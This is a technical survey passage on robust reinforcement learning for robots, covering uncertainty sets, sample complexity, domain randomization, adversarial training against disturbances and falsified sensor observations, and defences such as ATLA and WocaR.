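A robot that guards against changed dynamics can behave exactly like a risk-averse robot in unchanged dynamics. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chávez and Li, 2026) sets out the connection. If the probabilities of outcomes in the nominal model can shift within some divergence limit, the worst expected cost is a risk measure, which weighs bad outcomes more heavily than a plain average does.

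Conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst fraction of episodes, is a special case of the worst-case objective. For the worst tenth, the set of possible environments includes every reweighting that multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most ten. On the short path, the probability of a fall can therefore rise from 0.05 to 0.5, which gives an expected return of −20. The average over the worst tenth of trips is also −20, since half of those trips end in falls and the other half return 10. The equivalence holds only for sets that reweight existing outcomes, so risk aversion, like those sets, does not account for events missing from the nominal model.

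The result also depends on whether the robot applies the risk measure once, to the total cost of a trip, or again at every step. Chávez and Li call the first kind static and the second nested, and explain that the nested kind is closely related to rectangular sets. The two can give very different results. Suppose each of 50 steps has an independent 5 per cent chance of a bump. The average is 2.5 bumps per trip, and about 5.5 in the worst tenth of trips. If nature can instead make a bump ten times as likely at every step, the expected number is 25.

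The static measure is less pessimistic but harder to optimize, because the ordinary Bellman equation doesn't apply to it. Chávez and Li make the equation usable again by adding the cost so far to the state. For their class of measures, the best policy then needs no other memory of the past. For example, a robot that has already bumped into two shelves may have to drive differently from one in the same place that has hit none.

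Derman, Geist and Mannor showed in 2021 that robustness can also amount to regularization, the practice of adding a penalty during training that keeps a policy from becoming too extreme. Their simplest case concerns rewards. Let nature change the rewards of the actions in a state by any vector of length at most α. The worst expected reward in that state is then

Σ π(a) r(a) − α √(Σ π(a)²).

The penalty is largest for a policy that always takes the same action. If two actions are worth 1 and 0.9 and α is 0.5, always taking the better one has a worst case of 0.5, while choosing between them at random has a worst case of about 0.60. This advantage requires an s-rectangular set. If nature could lower each reward by α separately, every policy would lose the same amount and the robot would have no reason to randomize.

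When the dynamics can change as well, the formula gains a further penalty that grows with the size of the value function. A change in where the robot ends up matters more when some places are worth much more than others. The formula assumes that the uncertainty set is a ball in some norm. It is exact only if the worst-case change leaves valid probabilities; otherwise it overstates the loss in value.

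Many training algorithms already use an entropy bonus to reward a policy for acting randomly. Eysenbach and Levine proved in 2021 that this makes the policy robust to some changes in reward. Their result also covers some changes in dynamics, but only if the original reward is positive and the algorithm trains on a modified reward, which includes the logarithm of the original and a bonus for unpredictable next states. Training then maximizes only a lower bound on the worst-case return. The set of changes covered depends on the policy, so engineers who want protection on floors with a friction coefficient of 0.2 would have to check whether the set includes those floors.

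### What robustness costs in samples

So far the nominal model at the centre of U has been known exactly. Usually engineers have to estimate it from samples, and theorists ask how many they need to find a policy whose worst-case return is within ε of the best possible. The simplest setting assumes a simulator that can start from any state with any action. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, ordinary reinforcement learning needs about

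SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples, leaving out constants and logarithms.

One might expect robustness to cost more, since the policy has to cope with many environments. Whether it does depends on the distance. For total variation sets of radius ρ, Jiao and Li (2025), in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, credit Shi and colleagues with the optimal count,

SA / ((1 − γ)² max{1 − γ, ρ} ε²).

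This number of samples is never more than ordinary learning needs, and it is smaller once ρ exceeds 1 − γ. For chi-squared sets, however, Shi and colleagues found that robust learning can need many more samples than ordinary learning.

The range of the value function helps explain the total variation result. At every step, nature can send the robot to the worst state with probability ρ, whatever the robot does, which brings the values of good and bad starting states closer together. The gap in value between the best and worst states is at most 1/(1 − γ(1 − ρ)). With γ at 0.99, this bound is 100 when ρ is 0 and about 9 when ρ is 0.1. Errors in the estimated probabilities do less damage when the outcomes are closer in value.

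For Kullback–Leibler sets, the sample bounds also depend on m, the smallest non-zero probability in the nominal model. An outcome with probability m appears about once in 1/m samples, but it may be much more common in the worst case. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) proved tighter bounds for these sets in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*. The table shows the sample counts from the formulas for γ = 0.99, a radius of 0.1 and m = 0.01, divided by the ordinary count.

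| Uncertainty set | Samples needed, relative to ordinary learning |
|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 |
| Chi-squared | between 11 and 33 |
| Kullback–Leibler, earlier upper bound | up to 10,000 |
| Kullback–Leibler, bounds of 2026 | between 11 and 64 |

These figures are orders of magnitude because the constants are missing. A radius of 0.1 also means something different in each row, so the table is not a reason to choose total variation.

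When the Kullback–Leibler radius is at least log(1/m), nature can put all the probability on the worst outcome that the nominal model allows. Wang and colleagues show that the number of samples needed then falls to about SA/m, which does not depend on ε. The learner needs to know only which outcomes can happen, not how likely each one is, so it has to sample just long enough to see each of them once.

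### Learning from ordinary driving

Engineers cannot start a real robot in whatever state they want to sample, because the robot has to drive there. For total variation sets, Jiao and Li give an algorithm that learns from a single continuous run. When the robot reaches a high-value state, the algorithm sometimes treats the transition as if it had led to a fixed bad state instead. This imitates the worst-case transitions without a model of the dynamics. The algorithm needs no more samples than the same kind of non-robust learning, but the number grows in proportion to 1/μ, where μ is the share of time the run spends on its rarest state-action pair.

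He et al. explain why states that are rare in training make robust learning difficult. In ordinary learning, a state that the robot almost never reaches hardly affects its return. In the worst environment in U, the robot may reach that state all the time and have to act well there with little practice. They measure this mismatch as the ratio of visits under changed dynamics to visits in training. They prove that the number of samples must grow with this ratio, and that learning can become exponentially hard if the ratio is unbounded.

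Earlier work avoided the difficulty by assuming a fail state, which gives no reward and which the robot can't leave. The worst change to the environment is then always one that makes the robot more likely to enter that state, and the robot doesn't need to practise in situations it wouldn't normally encounter.

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, claim to need no such assumption. They write that rarely visited states cause no problems for chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler sets. Their bound for chi-squared sets grows with the fifth power of the episode length.

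This is hard to reconcile with a simple example. Suppose the robot skids with probability 1/4 at each step, whatever it does, and ten skids in a row bring it to a ledge where only one of two commands will save it. In training it reaches the ledge about once in a million trips. A chi-squared set of radius 3 includes an environment where every skid is certain, so in the worst case the robot reaches the ledge on every trip. It must reach the ledge at least once in training to learn which command is right, and each skid added to the sequence makes that four times rarer. The amount of training needed therefore grows faster than any fixed power of the trip length, so at radii this large the warning from He and colleagues seems right.

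For Kullback–Leibler sets, Ghosh and colleagues prove an upper bound that contains the factor exp(2H²), where H is the number of steps in a trip. For a ten-step trip, this factor is e²⁰⁰. Their lower bound has no such factor, so the gap between what is sufficient and what they have shown to be necessary is very wide.

### Paying for caution

Robustness usually lowers the return when the environment has not changed. On the nominal floor, a robot that takes the long path gets 1.06 less per trip than one that takes the short path, a reduction of 15 per cent. If the long path stays as it was, it gives the higher return whenever the real probability of a fall on the short path is above about 6.8 per cent. At 10 per cent, the short path returns only 4 per trip, and the long path returns 1.94 more.

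The worst-case objective ignores how likely the worst case is. Suppose the engineers think the probability of a fall is either 5 or 10 per cent. To get the highest average return, they should send the robot along the long path only if they give the 10 per cent case more than about a 35 per cent chance. A robust method that includes this case in its uncertainty set chooses the long path however unlikely the case is.

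Critics therefore say that robust methods optimize for an environment the robot will almost never meet. Wiesemann and colleagues defend the methods when the set is built from data. If the set contains the true dynamics with 95 per cent confidence, then with at least that confidence the policy will do no worse than its worst-case score. An ordinary policy has no comparable guarantee, and for a robot beside a loading bay, that guarantee may justify a 15 per cent loss in performance.

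Nilim and El Ghaoui attribute much of the caution to badly shaped uncertainty sets. They argue against giving each transition probability its own interval, because such intervals can represent statistical uncertainty very poorly and lead to very conservative policies. The worst case can combine the least favorable values from many intervals, even though the data may make that combination extremely unlikely. Sets based on likelihood or Kullback–Leibler distance limit the total error and require little more computation.

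A softer approach removes the boundary of the set. In the regularized version that He and colleagues study, nature may choose any dynamics but incurs a penalty of β for each unit of distance from the nominal model. Large changes then matter only if they do enough damage to outweigh the penalty. With a Kullback–Leibler penalty and β = 109, the short path has a value of 6.07 and the long path 5.94, so the robot keeps to the short one. At β = 60, the short path's value falls to 5.05 while the long path's stays at 5.94, so the robot switches. This makes the policy less sensitive to where the engineer draws a boundary, though someone still has to choose β. Minimax regret changes the objective instead of the set, comparing a policy with the best one possible in each environment.

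These remedies adjust the size of the uncertainty set, but a set can be too cautious and too lenient at the same time. With a Kullback–Leibler radius of 3, the robust method assigns a probability of 1 to a fall on the short path, although falls happened on one trip in twenty. On the long path, it assigns a probability of about three in four to a blockage and zero to a fall.

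## Training for changed dynamics

To train a neural network to steer from camera images, engineers run it in simulators with changed physics and update it after each batch of trips, because they cannot use the table-based methods for computing a worst-case policy. The main simulator-based methods differ in who or what chooses the physics and in which trips are used for the next update.

### Drawing the physics at random

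In domain randomization, engineers train a policy in environments whose parameters they draw at random from a chosen range. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea to Jakobi, who in 1997 proposed slightly varying every aspect of a simulator that has a basis in reality and completely randomizing every aspect that has none. This prevents a controller from learning to depend on quirks of the simulator.

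In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector on simulated images with random colours, lights and camera positions. They hoped the network would handle real images as one more variation. The detector only located objects, and ordinary planning software moved the arm. Using this system, a real robot picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Leaving clutter out of the simulated scenes raised the detector's average error on cluttered real scenes from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres.

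Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, randomized the physics instead. Their policy had to push a puck to a target on a table with a seven-jointed arm. Training repeated these steps:

1. Draw a random target and random values for 95 parameters, including the masses of the arm's parts, the friction of the puck and the height of the table.
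2. Run the policy for one episode with those values. Most stay fixed until the episode ends, but sensor noise and the time between actions vary at every step.
3. Adjust the policy to raise its average return over all draws.

During training, the mass of each part of the arm varied from a quarter to four times its default, and joint damping varied from a fifth to twenty times its default. The network that estimated values during training received the true parameters, but the policy did not, because they would be unavailable on the real arm. The method relies on the real arm behaving enough like some of the simulated versions. Because the target moved between episodes, a policy that always pushed the puck to the same place would have earned little reward, so the set-up also guarded against learning that wrong goal.

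### What the average hides

Domain randomization maximizes the average return across sampled environments, but a policy with a high average can still fail badly in a few of them. Suppose policy A returns 100 in 95 per cent of environments and −100 in the other 5 per cent, where the robot crashes, while policy B returns 80 in all of them. A's mean is 90, so maximizing the mean selects A. Over the worst 10 per cent of environments, however, half of A's returns are −100 and half are 100, so A averages 0 and B averages 80. In the worst fraction α of environments, A averages 100 − 10/α if α is at least 0.05 and −100 if α is smaller, so B does better for every α below one half.

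*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) trains a policy only on its worst runs. Each round draws 240 sets of physical parameters for a simulated robot, runs the policy once with each, and updates it using only the 24 runs with the lowest returns. With policy A, about 12 of the 240 runs would be crashes, which is 5 per cent of the full batch but half of the runs used for the update. The distribution of parameters stays fixed during this training, and the engineers have to believe that it resembles the real uncertainty.

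Discarding good runs from the start made learning unstable, since the policy needs some good runs to discover what works. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used all the runs for the first 100 rounds and the worst tenth for the next 100. They tested the results on a hopping robot over a grid of masses, frictions and other parameters:

| Training runs used | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile |
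|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with typical parameters | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 646 |
| All draws | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 1,928 |
| Worst 10% of draws | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,223 |

Concentrating training on the worst tenth of draws lowered the mean return by 5 per cent but more than doubled the tenth percentile. According to Rajeswaran and colleagues, a return above 2,500 roughly means that the hopper lasts the whole episode without falling. The policy trained on all draws had the highest mean in the table, but by that standard it fell in more than a quarter of the test environments. The policy trained on the worst tenth still fell in at least 5 per cent of them.

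EPOpt ranks single runs, so a low return may come from an unlucky start as well as from difficult physics. It can also miss rare failures. If one run in a thousand crashes, about four in five batches of 240 runs contain no crash. Crashes affect training only by lowering the return, because EPOpt, unlike SPiDR, has no separate cost budget.

### Letting an opponent choose the forces

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, argue that errors in a simulator act like extra forces. Higher friction, for instance, amounts to a push against the direction of motion. They leave the simulator's masses and frictions at their nominal values and train a second network, the adversary, to push the robot at chosen points such as its feet. The adversary's reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. Training alternates between two phases:

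1. Hold the adversary fixed and adjust the policy for several rounds to raise its return.
2. Hold the policy fixed and adjust the adversary for several rounds to lower that return.

The engineers set a limit on the adversary's force, which works like the radius of an uncertainty set. On a simulated two-legged walker with no disturbance, the best policy trained this way scored 5,854, compared with 5,418 for ordinary training. The two methods scored about the same on a hopper and a swimmer. When Pinto and colleagues changed mass and friction in the test, their policies generally kept more of their return than ordinarily trained ones, even though neither parameter had varied in training. This supports the idea that forces can stand in for some other changes. But a limited push on the feet cannot imitate every change, such as a delay between command and movement.

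Training the policy and the adversary in alternation may not converge. If the adversary always pushes the robot to the left, the policy learns to lean right. The adversary then starts to push right, and the policy unlearns the lean in the next phase. Pinto and colleagues also warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can always prevent the robot from doing its task.

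This happened in a driving experiment in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), where policies trained by this kind of alternation did badly on both safety and efficiency, probably because the adversary became too strong for the driver to recover. Results improved with fictitious self-play, in which each side trains against an average of the other's past behaviour, combined with a partly cooperative reward for the adversary. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) describes other attempts to stabilise training, such as restricting the adversary's disturbances or increasing its strength in stages.

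### Giving more weight to harder simulators

Most physics simulators produce exactly one result for each command. A Kullback–Leibler set around such a model contains only the model itself, whatever the radius, because every other result has probability zero. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, get around this with a collection of simulators that have different physical parameters. Each training round has four steps:

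1. Run the current policy in the nominal simulator.
2. For the states it visits, sample possible next states from the whole collection.
3. Shift probability towards the worse next states, within a Kullback–Leibler budget, and adjust the policy using the resulting pessimistic values. This applies the robust Bellman equation to samples. A second network predicts how strong the shift should be in each state, which saves solving for it every time.
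4. Score each simulator by the average value of the states it leads to, and give low-scoring simulators more weight in the next round.

A simulator with score h and starting weight w₀ gets a new weight proportional to w₀ exp(−βh), where a second budget determines β. Suppose three simulators represent dry, damp and wet concrete, start with equal weights and have scores of 10, 9 and 5. With β at 0.2, their new weights are about 20, 25 and 55 per cent, so the policy gets most of its practice on wet concrete but still trains on the other two.

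Each simulator's parameters stay fixed, while the budgets can follow a schedule that helps keep training stable. Kim and Sreenath describe the method as robust beyond the environments in the collection. This is partly right, since the worst case can switch simulators at every step and so produce sequences that no single simulator would. But the method can only reweight next states that some simulator in the collection produces, so it cannot add an effect that all of them lack.

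The most demanding test was a simulated quadrotor carrying a load on a flexible cable. Training used loads of up to 0.25 kilograms on cables of up to half a metre. The test doubled both limits and the range of random forces. Kim and Sreenath's policy never crashed, while crash rates were 12 per cent for domain randomization, 16 for EPOpt, 25 for adversarial training and 40 for ordinary training. They say the rates come from 20 episodes, but 12 and 16 per cent of 20 are not whole numbers, so the actual number of episodes is unclear. Even 20 flights without a crash would be compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 14 per cent.

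### Starting with small changes

A policy that faces large changes from the start of training may never learn the task well. In *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025) trained simulated robots against a Kullback–Leibler uncertainty set with a large, fixed radius, then tested them with physical parameters up to 10 per cent off. A hopper's average return was 529, compared with 1,083 for ordinary training, and a walker's was 477, compared with 1,625. Even with parameters up to 50 per cent off, where the robust policies should have had an advantage, they did worse than ordinary ones on both robots. Domain randomization also did worse than ordinary training on these two robots, but better on a simulated cheetah.

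Satheesh and colleagues start with a small radius and let the training progress decide how fast it grows. After each round, the new radius is

ρ_next = ρ + k [2α(ρ_target − ρ) − cB],

where k is a step size, α sets how strongly the schedule pulls towards the target, c is γ/(1 − γ), and B estimates how much value the policy would lose per unit of extra radius. When a larger set would cost the policy a lot, growth slows or even reverses.

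When parameters were off by up to 10 per cent, this schedule scored 1,280 on the hopper and 2,015 on the walker. Across all tests, Satheesh and colleagues report an average gain of 24.1 per cent over the alternatives. However, each method had only five training runs, and the schedule's confidence interval on the hopper overlaps with that of ordinary training. A simple linear schedule scored 894 on the hopper and 896 on the walker, both below ordinary training, so a gradual increase alone does not explain the improvement.

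The bracket in the formula becomes zero when ρ equals ρ_target − cB/(2α), so the radius stops growing before it reaches the target as long as extra robustness still reduces value. When γ is 0.99, c is 99, and the gap can be large unless α is large too. The radius at the end of training therefore describes the policy better than the target radius does.

### One cautious policy or one that adapts

The methods described so far can all produce a policy that behaves the same way on every floor, which can make the warehouse robot slower than necessary. If it brakes half a metre before an obstacle and the friction coefficient may be as low as 0.2, it must not drive faster than about 1.4 metres per second. On dry concrete, 2 metres per second would be safe, but a robot that cannot tell the floors apart has to drive at the lower speed everywhere.

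Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, prove that no amount of training removes the loss a policy incurs when it can't tell apart two environments that require different actions. Suppose two environments look identical in some state, each has a different best action, and the wrong action loses at least δ. A policy that takes the first environment's best action with probability q, and the second's otherwise, loses at least (1 − q)δ in the first environment and qδ in the second, so it loses at least δ/2 in one of them. The same argument applies to safety when the safe action differs between environments.

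A policy with memory can do better because its recent experience contains information about the hidden parameters. Peng and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries forward a summary of earlier steps, and let training determine what the summary should contain.

In *RMA: Rapid Motor Adaptation for Legged Robots*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) first trained a walking policy that received a short code computed from the simulator's true friction, load and other parameters. They then held this policy fixed and trained a second network to estimate the code from the robot's recent states and actions. The real robot uses this estimate because it has no access to the true parameters.

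Latent-variable methods such as PEARL and VariBAD also estimate how uncertain the latent code is. In Han and Feng's version, each recorded step contributes a bell-shaped estimate, and the product of these estimates narrows as steps accumulate. The robot starts deployment weighing bad outcomes heavily, then gives them less weight as the estimate improves.

Adapting is preferable when the hidden parameter stays the same long enough to measure and measuring it does no harm. The robot can test its brakes gently in an empty aisle, but skidding at the edge of a loading bay to measure grip would be unsafe, and driving at a steady speed reveals little about braking. If a spill appears ahead, the robot will assign high confidence to an estimate from dry concrete that is now wrong. In these cases the slower, cautious policy is safer. Adaptation must also generalize, since a network that learned to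 recognize friction between 0.2 and 0.6 may produce almost any code on ice.

### Learning from recorded data

When engineers have no good simulator and aren't allowed to experiment, they can use offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from a fixed set of recordings of past operation. The warehouse might have a few hours of recordings from its own robot and thousands from a similar robot with different wheels. Adding the second set gives the policy more to learn from, but also trains it on dynamics that the warehouse's robot doesn't have.

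Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, found that policies trained on such mixtures were fragile when the dynamics changed again at test time, particularly if there was little data from the target robot. Their method, DROCO, changes the Bellman equation to value actions pessimistically in case the dynamics change later, and to treat recorded transitions with caution if they do not fit the target robot. These corrections can make the estimated values too low or too high, so DROCO also uses an adjustable penalty and a loss function that gives very large errors less influence. Qiao and colleagues report better results than strong existing methods across various changes in dynamics.

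Unlike simulator methods, offline methods are limited by what their recorded data contain. EPOpt can sample a slippery floor and run the policy on it, but if all the recordings were made on dry concrete, they contain no long skids for an offline method to weight more heavily.

### From simulator to hardware

Peng and colleagues tested their puck-pushing policies on a real arm without further training. They had done little to calibrate the simulator, and the joints of the simulated and real arms moved quite differently in response to the same commands.

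| Policy | Success on the real arm | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, all parameters randomized | 89% | 28 |
| Memory, masses of the arm's parts fixed | 64% | 22 |
| Memory, puck friction fixed | 48% | 27 |
| Memory, time between actions fixed | 29% | 17 |
| Memory, no sensor noise | 25% | 12 |
| Last eight states and actions as input, all randomized | 70% | 20 |
| No memory, all randomized | 67% | 12 |
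| No memory, nothing randomized | 0% | 10 |

Policies succeeded only when trained with randomization. The advantage of memory is less certain, because with so few trials the gap between 67 and 89 per cent could be chance.

The timing result shows how hard it is to guess which parameters matter. The random delay added an average of only 1 to 8 milliseconds to a 40-millisecond step, yet leaving it out of training cut the success rate from 89 to 29 per cent. An engineer listing important changes might easily have put the weight of the arm first. Simulated tests also predicted real performance poorly. The policy trained without randomization succeeded in 51 per cent of simulated episodes with random physics but failed in all ten real trials.

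*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (OpenAI, 2019) extended the approach with a training program that widened each parameter's range whenever the policy did well at the edge of that range, so nobody had to fix the final ranges in advance. A conventional solver chose the moves, and the policy carried them out with a five-fingered hand. On the hardest scrambles, the best policy finished in 2 of 10 trials and got at least halfway in 6.

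Li, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control*, report that the two-legged robot Cassie completed a 400-metre dash with a policy trained in simulation. One completed run shows that a policy can transfer from simulation to a real robot, but a site manager would need repeated trials, like those with the puck, to estimate how often the robot will fall.

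Simulators also leave out some physical effects. Tobin and colleagues list bending parts, slack in gears, wear and the motion of fluids among those that simulators did not capture in 2017. Randomizing other parameters sometimes helps a policy cope with an effect that was missing from training. Rajeswaran and colleagues kept the hopper's mass fixed in training while varying friction, damping and inertia, and the policy still coped with a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass had varied too. Peng and colleagues stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck and saw 91 per cent success, about the same as without it. But the packet mainly made the puck more slippery, and training had already covered a fiftyfold range of friction. In both experiments the missing effect resembled something the policy had encountered in training, and this can't be assumed when a person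 steps into the aisle.

These success rates also measure only whether the task was done. Peng and colleagues counted an episode as a success if the puck lay within seven centimetres of the target at the end, so an episode in which the arm struck the table could still have counted.

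## Training for false observations

A dirty lens or a faulty distance sensor makes the robot act on false observations, though the warehouse itself hasn't changed. On dry concrete, the robot starts to brake half a metre from a shelf and stops within 34 centimetres, leaving 16 centimetres to spare. It still stops in time if the sensor overstates the distance by 5 centimetres, but with an error of 20 centimetres it hits the shelf, even though the floor, the brakes and the policy are the same as in training.

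### A decision process with false states

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines a state-adversarial Markov decision process to model false observations. At each step, an adversary sees the true state s and shows the policy a false state ŝ from a set B(s) of states near s. In most experiments, B(s) contains every state whose readings each differ from the true ones by at most a small amount ε. The policy chooses its action based on ŝ, but the environment's next state depends on that action and the true state s. The adversary can represent a real attacker or the worst sensor error within the bound.

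The adversary here can only make the policy take an action it would have taken elsewhere in the ball, whereas nature, in the robust decision processes described earlier, changes what an action leads to. A policy that acts the same way throughout the ball is immune, so the damage depends on the policy as well as the sensor.

For a fixed policy π, the value under the worst adversary satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) Σ p(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

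where the first sum runs over actions and the second over next states. Zhang and colleagues prove that repeated sweeps converge to the solution, as they do for the robust Bellman equation.

### Why the best attack is a learning problem

The equation has the form of an ordinary Bellman equation with the adversary as the agent. The adversary chooses ŝ as its action and receives −r as its reward, and its environment is the warehouse together with the robot's fixed policy. Anyone who can run the policy can therefore train an attacker with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without access to the policy's weights.

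Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained an attacker to feed false readings to simulated robots. Earlier attacks mostly looked for the false state that would do the most harm at the current step. A learned attacker can plan ahead, for example by steering the robot towards a place where later false readings do more damage. On Ant, a four-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward, an ordinary policy had a return of 5,687. Random errors of up to 0.15 in each normalized reading lowered it only to 5,261. With errors of the same size, the strongest earlier attack lowered it to 268, and the learned attacker lowered it to −872 by making the robot walk backwards. Testing only with random noise would have suggested that sensor errors hardly mattered.

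### Why the best defence may need memory

An ordinary decision process always has a best policy that is deterministic and needs no memory. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that such a policy may not exist when an adversary controls the observations. Suppose the dock is in either the left or the right aisle, the robot gets one try, and the adversary can make each case look like the other. A robot that follows its camera will always go the wrong way. One that always turns left succeeds only when the dock is on the left. A robot that tosses a coin succeeds half the time in both cases, which no deterministic policy can match. But no policy is best in both cases, because always turning left is best when the dock is on the left and always turning right is best when it is on the right.

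If the robot can turn back, memory solves the problem. After finding a dead end on the left, it goes right, whatever the camera shows. In general, once the adversary's behaviour is fixed, the robot faces a partially observable decision process, in which it has to infer the true state from a history of unreliable observations. If a robot drives towards a shelf and sees the distance increase, it can tell that a reading is wrong, but only if it remembers the earlier reading.

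The 2021 paper demonstrates this on a small grid with a goal and several traps. An adversary that could shift the observed position by one cell made the best ordinary policy run into a trap repeatedly. The agent stored its values in a table, so a neural network could not have caused this failure. A planning program then computed a policy with eight memory states, which earned almost the full reward against the same adversary. Such programs work only on small problems, so Zhang and colleagues used a recurrent network for the simulated robots.

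### Penalizing changes of action

The simplest remedy, training the policy under attack, worked poorly when Zhang and colleagues tried it on a hopping robot in 2020. They used a comparatively weak attack on half of the training steps. The resulting policy's return was 174 even without an attack, compared with 3,168 for ordinary training.

They had more success with a penalty on how much the policy's action can change within the ball. Many policies for continuous control output a mean command μ(s) and add random noise with covariance Σ. The penalty for a visited state s is then

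½ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)).

This is the squared change in the command, measured relative to the policy's randomness. The training program either searches the ball for the maximum or computes an upper bound on it by tracking, layer by layer, how far the network's outputs can move. For policies that choose among a few discrete actions, the penalty applies when a false state in the ball could change the preferred action.

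A theorem motivates the penalty. If the policy's action probabilities differ by at most δ in total variation anywhere in any ball, the worst adversary lowers the value of a state by at most

2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] R δ,

where R is the largest reward in absolute terms. The bound is very loose. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor in front of δ is about 19,800, but no return can exceed 100. The theorem therefore adds nothing unless δ is below about half a per cent, and the evidence for the penalty comes from experiments.

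On the hopper, with ε at 0.075, the strongest of five attacks cut an ordinary policy's return from 3,168 to 733 and cut the return of a policy trained with the penalty from 3,523 to 1,403. On a simulated humanoid, the ordinary policy's return fell from 5,271 to 884, while the penalized policy's return fell only from 6,624 to 6,074. The penalty also improved the humanoid's return without an attack, possibly because smoother policies are easier to learn for a body with 376 state readings.

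### Training against a learned attacker

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proposed training policies against a learned attacker, since it is the strongest test. Their method, ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), updates the attacker and the policy in turn, holding one fixed while it updates the other. Pinto and colleagues had used the same alternation with an adversary that pushes the robot, whereas ATLA's attacker changes only the robot's observations.

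The table gives results for Ant with ε = 0.15. For each method, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies and reported the one with median robustness. The last column shows the lowest return under six kinds of attack, with hundreds of attackers in total.

| Training method | Return without attack | Lowest return under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,687 | −872 |
| Ordinary, with memory | 5,696 | −513 |
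| Action-change penalty | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| ATLA | 4,894 | 33 |
| ATLA, with memory | 5,612 | 716 |
| ATLA, with memory and penalty | 5,359 | 3,765 |

Memory alone hardly helped, because a policy trained without an attacker does not learn to discount false observations. ATLA alone did much worse than the penalty on this robot, which has 111 readings that an attacker can falsify. The combination did best. On the hopper and a two-legged walker, ATLA with memory did slightly better than the penalty, though results varied widely between episodes.

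Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to two separate weaknesses. A network may give a very different command when its input changes only a tiny amount, a problem the penalty directly addresses. A policy may also choose a course on which even small mistakes are harmful, and only training that accounts for long-term consequences can correct that.

### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

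Training a second network to attack the first requires many extra runs. It also mainly protects the policy from attackers seen in training. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports that a simulated walker trained with a later, stronger version of ATLA learned to hop on one leg, which the researchers consider a possible sign of overfitting to one attacker. Their method, WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), needs no attacker during training.

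Liang and colleagues start from the set A(s) of all actions that the policy would take somewhere in the ball around s. An attacker can choose any action in this set and no other. The worst-case value of taking action a in state s is therefore

Q(s, a) = expected value of { r + γ min over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′, a′) }.

Training then adds the following steps to an ordinary algorithm:

1. For each recorded transition, compute bounds on the policy's outputs throughout the ball around the next state. This gives a set that contains A(s′) and may be somewhat larger.
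2. Train a separate value network towards the right-hand side of the equation, using the lowest value in that set.
3. Adjust the policy to raise this worst-case value along with the ordinary one.
4. Penalize changes of action within the ball, with more weight on states where the best and worst actions differ most in value.

The third step addresses the choice of route. Suppose the action-change penalty limits the effect of a false reading to pushing the robot 10 centimetres off course, whether it takes the short path along the edge of the loading bay or the long one around it. That deviation causes a fall only on the edge route, so that route has a low worst-case value and the policy learns to avoid it. The fourth step concentrates the penalty on states where the choice of action makes a big difference. In the video game Pong, the choice matters a lot when the ball is close to the paddle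 and hardly at all when it is far away.

Because the set in the first step may be too large, the exact solution of the equation may understate the true worst-case value but never overstate it, which makes it a safe estimate in theory. In practice, a network approximates the solution and can be wrong in either direction, so its estimate is not a guaranteed lower bound. Liang and colleagues found that the network's estimate followed the trend of the returns they measured under attack, though on a different scale.

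On BankHeist, a game the policy plays from screen images, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 3 of 255 brightness levels. The strongest learned attack lowered the return of an ordinary policy from 1,308 to 102. With the action-change penalty the return fell from 1,245 to 489, and with WocaR from 1,220 to 754. Under a simpler attack that only tries to change the policy's action at each step, the penalty and WocaR policies still had returns of 1,176 and 1,214, so that test alone would have shown little of the difference between them. On three of four simulated robots, WocaR needed about half as many training steps as ATLA.

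A 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues suggests caution in using these methods against errors they were not designed for. It covered robust algorithms, including ATLA with and without the action-change penalty, under 273 combinations of task and change. Robust methods did better than ordinary ones on average, but both got markedly worse as the changes grew. The kind of change a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well. A site manager who worries about a sensor therefore has to test an ATLA policy on errors typical of that sensor.

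### Certificates from added noise

All the returns under attack quoted so far are upper limits on the true worst case, since a better attacker might lower them further. On Ant, for example, the strongest older attack reduced the return of a penalized policy from 2020 to 3,412, and the learned attacker of 2021 reduced it to 2,511.

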